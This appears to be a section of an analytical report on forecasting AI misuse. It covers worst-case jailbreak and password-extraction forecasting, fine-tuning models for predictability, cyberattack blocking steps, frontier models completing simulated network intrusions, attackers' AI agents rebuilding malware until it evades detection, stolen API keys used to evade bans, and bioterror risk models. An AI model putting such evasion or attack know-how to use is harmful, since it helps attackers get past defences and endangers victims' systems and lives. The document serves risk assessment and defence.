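The forecast depends on a log-linear tail, meaning the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in prompts. In the invented example, it rises by 0.5 each time. If the next two increases beyond the test were 0.7 and 0.9, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a 22% chance of getting a harmful answer instead of a 6.6% chance. If the scores levelled off, the forecast would be too high. A developer can't tell from the test results alone which of these will happen.

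The forecast also depends on a representative sample, one that includes the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contain text that a computer has optimised to make the model leak it. A test with 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment with 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts. Fitting a better curve wouldn't solve this, because scores on ordinary prompts may carry hardly any information about the others.

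Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, measure how far off the forecast is, and fine-tune the model to reduce the error. This training could make the model more predictable by making it riskier, so in the main version of the method they block any part of an update that would push up a prompt's risk score.

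In the password game, fine-tuning cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords held out of training, and the highest chance of a leak also fell greatly. The gains on the toxic WildChat prompts were smaller. The first attempts ruined the models, which mostly replied with asterisks. Gentler fine-tuning, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered ordinary questions normally.

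Fine-tuning of this kind needs examples of the rare prompts or similar ones. It can make a forecast more reliable for types of attack developers already know about, but probably not for types that attackers invent after release. Jones and colleagues similarly assume that users don't adapt to the model.

All of this work concerns prompts to one model, not harm in society. Even a perfect forecast of the worst prompt wouldn't show whether the sender could have found the same information elsewhere or could carry out the rest of the plan. Such a forecast would help a forecaster estimate an attacker's chance of success, but they would need other evidence to estimate the number of attackers and the damage they do.

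### Do minor incidents predict major ones?

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether minor accidents can be used to predict major ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Many companies concluded that if they prevented the minor accidents, the major ones would fall in proportion. JASON presents these ratios, known as Heinrich's pyramid, as a success for predicting large events from small ones, and doesn't mention the pyramid's critics.

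The safety engineer Fred Manuele, one of the best known of those critics, pointed out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records have disappeared. More recent statistics don't fit it well. In the United States, private employers' recorded injury rate fell by about a fifth during the 2010s, while the rate of workplace deaths hardly changed. Employers may have become less willing to record injuries, but many deaths probably also have different causes from most injuries.

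The standard example of where this can lead is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that it was managing safety well. But most personal injuries come from things like slips and falls, and the explosion happened because operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting it. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the tower's liquid level or pressure had been abnormally high during most of its start-ups over the previous five years. The equipment that released the liquid had also let out flammable vapour several times before. These minor incidents pointed to the disaster, but BP's managers were mainly tracking personal injuries.

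Nuclear regulators try to identify incidents that went partway to a particular disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They realised what was wrong in time, and the reactor was at low power, so the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later a very similar sequence at Three Mile Island ended in a partial meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses precursor analysis to calculate how likely each serious incident was to go on to damage the core, given the safeguards that were still working.

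Suppose that 20 incidents in 1,000 reactor-years each left only one safeguard in place, and that this safeguard fails once in every 1,000 uses. The expected number of meltdowns is then 0.02, or one every 50,000 reactor-years. If engineers knew only that no meltdown had occurred in those 1,000 reactor-years, they could conclude only that the rate was probably below one every 330 reactor-years or so. Precursors can therefore provide far more information than a clean record. But the calculation works only if engineers know the steps that lead to a meltdown and have measured how often the remaining safeguard fails.

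An AI company could try the same thing with misuse. An intrusion such as GTG-1002's, in which AI did most of the work, might have been only a few steps from shutting down the systems it stole data from. But nobody has good figures for how often attackers complete those steps, and a spy stealing data may not want to go further.

For biological attacks, JASON suggests collecting data on hoaxes, statements of intent, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts, and checking whether they correlate with small successful attacks. Aum Shinrikyo would have been a good case for this method. Two years after its failed anthrax attack, the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring thousands. Investigators later learned that it had also tried to obtain Ebola. But groups may hide or exaggerate their activities, which would distort the data.

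### Small and large events must share causes

All these methods work only if small and large events share causes. JASON adds that nobody can check this for events that have never happened. It is hard to check even for earthquakes, which have excellent records. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the Richter scale, but according to JASON, seismologists disagree about whether the largest ones come from the same physical process as the rest.

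Mohtadi and Murshid's estimates show that a forecast can be badly wrong if the largest events have a different main cause from smaller ones. They compared conventional attacks with chemical, biological and radiological ones, for which they compiled their own list of 450 incidents. They estimated the yearly chance of a day with at least 1,000 people killed or injured at 56% from conventional attacks and 28% from the others. For at least 10,000 people, the estimates were 3% from conventional attacks and 8% from the others. A forecaster who extended the trend in conventional attacks would have missed most of the risk at that scale. The exact percentages are unreliable because they come from very few large events, but a type of attack that is uncommon in the records can still account for most of the worst cases.

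In AI misuse, the condition is most plausible for fraud. An impersonation scam that takes $10,000 and one that takes $10 million both work by persuading somebody to send money, so records of smaller scams should help with estimates of larger ones. Cyberattacks only partly meet the condition. NotPetya relied on stolen passwords and known software flaws, as many ordinary break-ins do, but it did far more damage because it spread from machine to machine without anyone directing it. Records of ordinary break-ins can help a forecaster estimate how often attackers get in, but not how often they release malware that spreads on its own.

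A deliberate epidemic has hardly anything in common with the misuse that companies usually record. The attacker would need laboratory skills and a wish to kill strangers, while a typical scammer needs neither. A million more records of fraud would not help a forecaster estimate the risk of an epidemic.

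## How new capabilities and adapting attackers change the pattern

Even when small and large events share causes, the process that produces them can change, so past frequencies no longer match future ones. This is called distribution shift. In AI misuse, it can happen in four ways: a new model may carry out a step that used to stop attackers, new kinds of people may start attacking, attackers may change their methods to get round defences, and defenders may get the same tools as attackers.

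Forecasters can easily correct for some shifts. Suppose 90% of the people who try a certain attack are unskilled and succeed 1% of the time, while the other 10% are skilled and succeed 20% of the time. Overall, 2.9% of attempts succeed. If the skilled share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 6.7%. A forecaster can calculate this from the old records because each group still succeeds as often as before. But if a new model lets unskilled people succeed 20% of the time, the forecaster can't calculate the new rate from those records.

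### Steps that block an attack

Most attacks consist of several steps that all have to work. Suppose a hundred people each year try a break-in with four steps: getting a foothold in a network, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), spreading to the machines that matter, and turning the access into money.

| | Foothold | Exploit | Spreading | Getting paid | Successes per year |
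|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.000025 |
| Second model | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.00005 |
| Third model | 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.025 |
| Fourth model | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |

Writing the exploit and spreading are blocking steps at the start, meaning nearly everyone who reaches them fails. The third model makes success 500 times as likely as the second did, but there is still only one success every 40 years. The fourth model makes success another 500 times as likely, which raises the rate to about one a month. A forecaster with records of successful attacks would have seen none under the first three models and might have concluded that better models don't help attackers.

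Biology may currently look like the third row. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. But in Active Site's trial, AI gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. The two studies used different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but their results are what one would expect if hands-on skill is a blocking step and written instructions are not.

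AISI has measured how far models get through *The Last Ones*, its simulation of a cyberattack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. That is an improvement of less than 40%, but Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts.

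When a model gets stuck at one step of an attack, testers also learn little about its skill at the later steps. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, *Cooling Tower*, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so AISI learned little about its skill with the equipment. A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished *Cooling Tower* in three of ten attempts and *The Last Ones* in six of ten.

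These simulations had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The need to avoid detection may therefore still block attacks on well-defended networks.

### Did Mythos remove a blocking step?

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

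Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

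The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of model use through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, so people were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

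Curl, a heavily audited piece of software, was a useful test for Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla was more impressed and rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though it didn't find entirely new kinds of flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

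The uneven progress matters more to a forecaster than the average. If models could already find plenty of flaws, then unskilled people were more likely held back by the difficulty of turning a flaw into a working attack, and that is the skill at which models improved sharply. Epoch AI expects that if such skills became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

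Defenders have the same tools, and in this case they had them first. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (staged attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Forecasts based on past rates of successful attack could therefore be too high for companies that find and fix their flaws quickly. They could also be too low for slower companies, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit such flaws before everyone installs the fix.

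### When a risk assessment treats choices as chance

Attackers who respond to defences cause a different problem, which the US government faced well before modern AI. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of terrorists releasing each of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into stages and gives each possible outcome a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

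A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the method. In its 2008 report, the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* points out that event trees come from the study of storms and reactor accidents. Unlike a storm, a terrorist looks for the weakest defenses. The department's experts had estimated terrorists' choices without considering how much damage each choice would do, although terrorists often want to cause damage.

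The National Academies committee argued that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst should work out which attack the attackers would choose from what they want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences. The committee also objected to the way the department modelled a series of attacks, because all the assumptions would change after the first one. It also found clear mathematical errors, and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had fixed it.

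A base rate taken from a ban list has a similar weakness. If 55% of banned accounts were used to work on evading security tools, that share depends partly on which security tools the targets had that year.

### How defending one target can move the attack

One of the committee's alternatives treats the problem as a game in three moves. The defender invests in protection that is too large to hide. The attacker sees it and chooses the attack that will do the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the committee's report, write this as

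least worst damage = min over defences d, max over attacks a, min over responses m, of (damage from a under d − reduction from m)

Gregory Parnell and colleagues published a similar defender–attacker–defender model in 2010, in the form of a decision tree.

Brown and colleagues illustrate theirs with three kinds of attack, here called A, B and C, which each do 10 units of damage if the defender does nothing. To show how attack rates change, suppose there are 30 attacks a year, ten of each kind. The damage figures and costs below come from their example, and the yearly totals leave out the defender's response after the attack.

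| Defence | Cost | Damage per attack (A, B, C) | Yearly damage if attackers don't react | Yearly damage if all choose the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Programme 1 | 2 | 10, 5, 7 | 220 | 300 |
| Programme 2 | 3 | 6, 8, 7 | 210 | 240 |
| Both | 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 120 | 150 |

Programme 1 protects well against B and fairly well against C. If all the attackers switch to A, the number of A attacks rises from 10 to 30 a year and Programme 1 gains the defender nothing, although an analyst using last year's attack rates would have expected it to cut the damage by more than a quarter. Programme 2 reduces the damage, but only by about two-thirds as much as the analyst would expect from those rates. Adding Programme 1 to Programme 2 then helps a lot, because together they defend against every attack.

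With Programme 2 in place, the worst attack is B, at 8 units. The defender can then use its last move to divide its emergency response between B and C. This reduces both to 6.5 units, so the attacker no longer gains by choosing one over the other.

### Are probabilities still useful?

The game assumes that attackers see everything, want to do as much damage as possible and can switch freely. Brown and colleagues call their version conservative because it can overstate what attackers can do. Many real attackers are less capable, as Aum Shinrikyo was with anthrax, and criminals often stick with methods they know.

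Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough for assessing terrorism risk, and that event trees are still useful for breaking an attack into parts. A probability can express the defender's uncertainty about what a terrorist will decide, even though the terrorist doesn't decide at random. Experts can also account for attackers' likely reaction in their estimates.

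This seems right as long as the probability changes when the defences do. Suppose an analyst thinks that half of the 30 attackers will notice Programme 1 and switch to A, while the others carry on as before. The expected damage is then 260, halfway between the two figures in the table. The forecast still uses probabilities, but the analyst has estimated how attackers will respond instead of assuming that they won't. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) presents the two approaches as alternatives an analyst can choose between, and compares them using the example of screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

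Past behaviour can help estimate how many attackers will switch. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, from the research organisation RAND, uses past responses by al-Qaeda and associated groups to work out how they prefer to adapt, and examines online jihadist forums and seized documents for the reasons behind their decisions. Records of how attackers reacted to earlier defences remain useful after a new defence appears, even though old attack rates may then be a poor guide.

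A harder objection is that attackers may know things the experts don't. A group that has tested its malware against a security product knows whether the product will catch it, while the defender's experts can only guess. AI has made such testing easier. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Attackers used to need time and skilled work to get around a new detection rule. A forecaster who expected a new rule to work against this group for as long as earlier ones had would probably be too optimistic.

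Attackers also adapt to bans. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys (credentials that let software use a paid AI service), mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Bans may therefore move some misuse into accounts that appear to belong to legitimate customers, where it is harder to count.

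### From one campaign to many kinds of attacker

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the use of AI agents to carry out most of a break-in had spread to every class of actor it had investigated. When the company disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which worked this way, in November 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the method to remain mostly with governments for at least a few years.

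| Who was behind it | What the AI agents did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked spies | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates | Searched for software flaws around the clock, scouted foreign government networks | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Did nearly all the work in one theft of login tokens | Over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours |
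| Russian-speaking criminals | Repeated one method of attack against AI companies | About 30 companies in four days |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Scouted targets, reviewed code, checked findings | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Even a handful of hand-picked cases is enough to show that a forecast limited to governments would have failed within ten months.

Part of the explanation is that anyone can now download the software that organises the agents. PentAGI, a publicly available framework for automated hacking, does much of what GTG-1002's operators had to set up themselves, and several of the later groups used it or something similar. The models also improved during those months, but none of these operations used a Mythos-class model. A company that checks for distribution shift only when it releases a new model could miss a change like this, which came partly from attackers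 copying a method.

Access to capable models is also widening. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the "Five Eyes") as a sign that they no longer think such cyber skills can be kept from malicious actors.

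### What tends to carry over

Attackers' motives have changed the least. In Anthropic's cases, the Russian group went after Ukrainian officials and drone makers, the criminals wanted data they could sell or use for extortion, and the hacktivist attacked political parties and published people's details. These aims are all older than AI. People also still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it.

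Attackers also still prefer easy methods. Anthropic writes that "the attacks themselves are familiar", and lists stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing among them. The hacktivist did use a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the Chinese-speaking team found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. But these flaws were of known kinds, and none of the operations depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. Records of past attacks are therefore still a good guide to what most organisations should protect first.

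Past targets are a less reliable guide to future ones, because lower costs change which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 in labour and works one time in ten. It pays only against victims from whom the attacker can get more than $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, that threshold falls to $10,000. Attackers have the same motives and preference for easy money as before, but they now attack small organisations they previously ignored. AI companies have also become targets, because attackers can use their keys to get computing power that somebody else pays for.

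The barriers of skill, scale and speed have changed far more:

- **Skill:** AISI reports that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Anthropic says investigators can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication who is behind it.
- **Scale:** After breaking into one software provider, a ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
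- **Speed:** Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

A faster, more automated attack isn't necessarily more harmful. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic describes. Forecasters can probably use the records more reliably to estimate the harm from one break-in of a familiar type than to predict how many there will be.

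### Is the change slow enough to monitor?

There is good reason to think these changes are gradual. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves grew from under ten minutes of expert work in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. IAPS notes that models were already showing sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025. Even Mythos Preview was only months ahead of the trend. On Epoch AI's central estimate, extending the trend would have led someone to expect a model that good at writing exploits by about November 2026.

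The sceptics could also point to what happened after the announcement. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that early fears looked exaggerated and that many security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments. That is weak evidence, since only a month had passed and Anthropic had restricted access to the model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) gives a better reason for calm because it reported that the results still depended on people who could direct the models and check their work, which would mean human skill was still a blocking step.

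By December, two OpenAI models had solved a harder simulation in tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with stronger security controls than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) explains that it imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public wouldn't get the same performance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

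A steady trend in skill can produce a sudden change in what attackers can do. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi thinks Mythos fits the earlier trend after allowing for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. But he also thinks it crossed a threshold beyond which its hacking skills became frightening.

The rate of progress has also been hard to estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete doubles. The institute's estimate of the doubling time was eight months in November 2025 but had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, close to what the research group METR had found for software tasks. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and did so well on the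 longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits accurately.

Capability tests can give earlier warning than reports of misuse because developers and governments can run them before a release. Anthropic's September report included cases from as far back as the previous December. According to AISI's figures, open-weight models can catch up with closed ones in those nine months, which puts the same capabilities beyond any company's monitoring.

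Investigators can also get more warning from misuse records if they note how far each attempt got. In the invented break-in, successes stayed at one every 40 years with the third model, but the number of people who got past the exploit step rose from one every ten years to 50 a year. Anyone counting those people would have known that only one step still blocked them.

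## Combining misuse history with tests of AI capability

Capability tests can indicate that a step in an attack no longer blocks attackers, but a test score isn't a probability of harm. To estimate that probability, researchers usually start with the risk without AI, estimated from history, split it into factors, and adjust the factors that the tests suggest AI will change. Detailed examples have been published for biological attacks and cybercrime.

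### A baseline for epidemic attacks by individuals

Righetti applied the method in 2025 to epidemics that one to five people start on purpose. He multiplies six factors:

yearly deaths = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths if there is one

People with the means are those who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus, such as influenza, in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them. Operational success is the share of those who succeed in the laboratory who would also manage everything else, including getting the materials and avoiding the police. Righetti makes separate estimates for three groups, because people with more training are more likely to succeed and perhaps more likely to try.

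| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

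Expected attacks across all the groups total 7.7 per 1,000 years, or one every 130 years. Righetti assumes that one attack in five causes an epidemic, which gives a yearly risk of about 0.15%. The rows for capable people and expected attacks come from multiplying his central estimates. He ran 100,000 simulations that drew each factor from a range, so his published totals differ a little (for example, 89,000 capable people, compared with 97,500 in the table).

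In his summary table, Righetti labels the operational figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but in his text he defines them as success rates, which fits his total of 89,000 much better. He also writes that he raised the figure for less trained people to 50%, but he uses 26% in his calculation. At 50%, the baseline would be about 0.19%.

Past attacks inform only some of the inputs. The numbers of people come from American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world. Righetti based the estimate of operational success on a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents succeeded. He then raised that rate because anyone who had mastered the laboratory work would probably be more capable than the average plotter.

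Laboratory success depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from bomb plots and earlier attempts at biological weapons that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. At that rate, only 8% of those willing to work for a month would last a year. Experts estimated that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making the virus within three months and a 7% chance within a year. An AI system that helped only very patient people would therefore add few attackers.

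The share who try is the hardest input to estimate. Righetti found about two comparable cases among science and engineering graduates in 30 years, or 0.01 per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which he used as another reference class, give about 0.1 per million. He settled on 0.03. The public record may also be far from complete. It contains about eight American incidents with the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him the true number was above ten a year.

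Righetti based the chance of an epidemic mostly on private conversations with experts, who disagreed widely. He used natural pandemics to estimate deaths, and arrived at an average of 2.5 million. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, and several of the inputs are judgements, so the 0.15% is not a historical rate, even though it looks like one.

### How 0.15% a year becomes about 1%

Righetti then imagines that future AI passes two tests. In the first, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates in a trial to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

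The laboratory trial would directly change one input, the graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to 11%. Righetti changes several others using his own judgement. He doubles laboratory success for the biologists and raises it to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the share of graduates and of less trained people who try, because more of them may think it worthwhile once they know AI improves their chances. He leaves operational success unchanged. AI would help with planning, but the people who reached that stage would be less capable on average, and he assumes the two effects roughly cancel out.

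| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| People who could do it | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 |

An attack would now occur about every 18 years, and the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.1% (Righetti's simulations give 1.05%). His count of capable people grows 11-fold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack. The biologists' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters to a fifth.

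Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much of the rise depends on judgement. If only the graduates' laboratory success changed, the risk would be 0.47%. If the other two groups' laboratory success also changed, it would be 0.68%, and doubling the share who try would bring it to 1.1%. The trial would account for only about a third of the rise. The rest comes from assumptions that the trial wouldn't test, and no test of an AI system could show how many more people would want to start an epidemic.

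Righetti's 90% range is 0.02–1.4% for the baseline and 0.15–12.75% with AI. Both estimates use many of the same uncertain inputs. If ten times as many people try as he thinks, both figures are ten times too low, but AI still raises the risk sevenfold. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in this scenario, and his estimate of the relative increase is more reliable than his estimate of the risk with or without AI.

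Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000. Both figures are medians of the simulations. Multiplying the central inputs gives nearly twice as many deaths, about 3,800 and 28,000. The average matters more than the median for a harm with a heavy tail. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, he estimates 52,000 deaths a year, mostly because the epidemics would be deadlier.

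### Do other forecasters agree?

Six subject experts and five generalists with strong forecasting records reviewed Righetti's work and made their own estimates. The median reviewer thought the yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Among the experts alone, the median estimate rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. The experts expected about 350,000 capable people in the AI scenario, roughly a third of Righetti's number.

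The medians are close to his, but individual reviewers disagreed so much that, on some inputs, one person's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. The reviewers had also read a draft with his reasoning and figures, which probably drew their answers towards his.

The experts and generalist forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. The median expert's estimate, which was for a larger epidemic than his, rose fivefold (from 0.3% to 1.5%) if AI matched top virologists, fairly close to Righetti's sevenfold increase. But the two results are not independent, because Righetti used the survey for several of his inputs and the institute picked his five generalist reviewers from the survey's respondents.

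The survey asked experts for the total risk in each of 13 scenarios for AI capabilities. This let them account for kinds of attack that a six-factor calculation leaves out, such as those by states or large groups. But if one expert answered 0.1% and another 2%, the numbers alone wouldn't show whether they disagreed about laboratory skill, motives or how viruses spread.

In one scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute, a package of safeguards cut the median expert's risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. The package included protection against jailbreaks, compulsory screening by DNA suppliers, and a rule that frontier models must stay proprietary. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply while companies can still release frontier models for anyone to download.

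### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

In two SaferAI papers from December 2025, Murray and colleagues turn the method into a procedure that works for any new AI model. They describe the general procedure in the methodology paper and apply it to nine kinds of attack in the cyber paper.

The researchers began by combining types of attacker, target and method, which can produce hundreds of scenarios (560 in the methodology paper's example). They kept nine, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. They favoured attacks with a long history and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to help very little.

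For each scenario, they estimated a baseline from case studies, police and government data, and security companies' reports, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. A specialist then checked the figures. To test such checks, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The researchers used two benchmarks to measure AI's abilities. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or fix. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five for each input. They asked specialists to suppose that each of these tasks in turn was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely attackers would be to complete a certain step with that model's help. The specialists answered in two rounds, using a version of the Delphi method.

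Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Groups | Attempts per group | Success | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 100 | 10 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| A medium task | 110 | 12 | 6% | $210,000 | $17 million |
| The hardest task | 150 | 20 | 8% | $250,000 | $60 million |

No input more than doubles, but the yearly loss grows sixfold. A company developing a new AI model can run the benchmark and look up the corresponding row without asking the specialists again.

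AI models available at the time already increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose again for a future model that could solve every task. AI didn't consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse. Across the scenarios, it helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

The nine human specialists estimated AI's effect in only one of the scenarios, because a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. For the others, the researchers asked AI models to play five security specialists with different backgrounds and averaged their answers. In the scenario both groups assessed, the AI models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower, which lowered their estimates of total risk. The gap widened as the benchmark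 tasks got harder, and the AI models were also more confident. If the human specialists were right, the other eight scenarios probably understate the risk from strong AI, but there is no record of actual losses to check either group's estimates against.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme attacks do much of the damage. They ask each specialist for a best guess and a range for the average loss. If the range is $100,000 to $500,000, every simulated attack costs an amount within it, and none costs billions, as NotPetya did. Widening the range a little wouldn't fix this, because the range reflects uncertainty about the average, not variation between attacks. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

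Some of the links between benchmarks and attacks are also weak. Neither benchmark tests how well AI can deceive people, so the specialists had to infer this from hacking tasks. The calculation doesn't automatically increase the number of attackers when attacks become more likely to succeed, although the researchers expect that to happen. Benchmarks also become too easy quickly. According to Murray and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench and Claude 4.5 solved 60%. Once AI models solve every task, the benchmark can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

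### Testing AI's help in a real laboratory

The Active Site trial measured one of these inputs instead of asking experts to guess it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half of the 153 novices were given AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants got objectives and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

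The main outcome was whether someone completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

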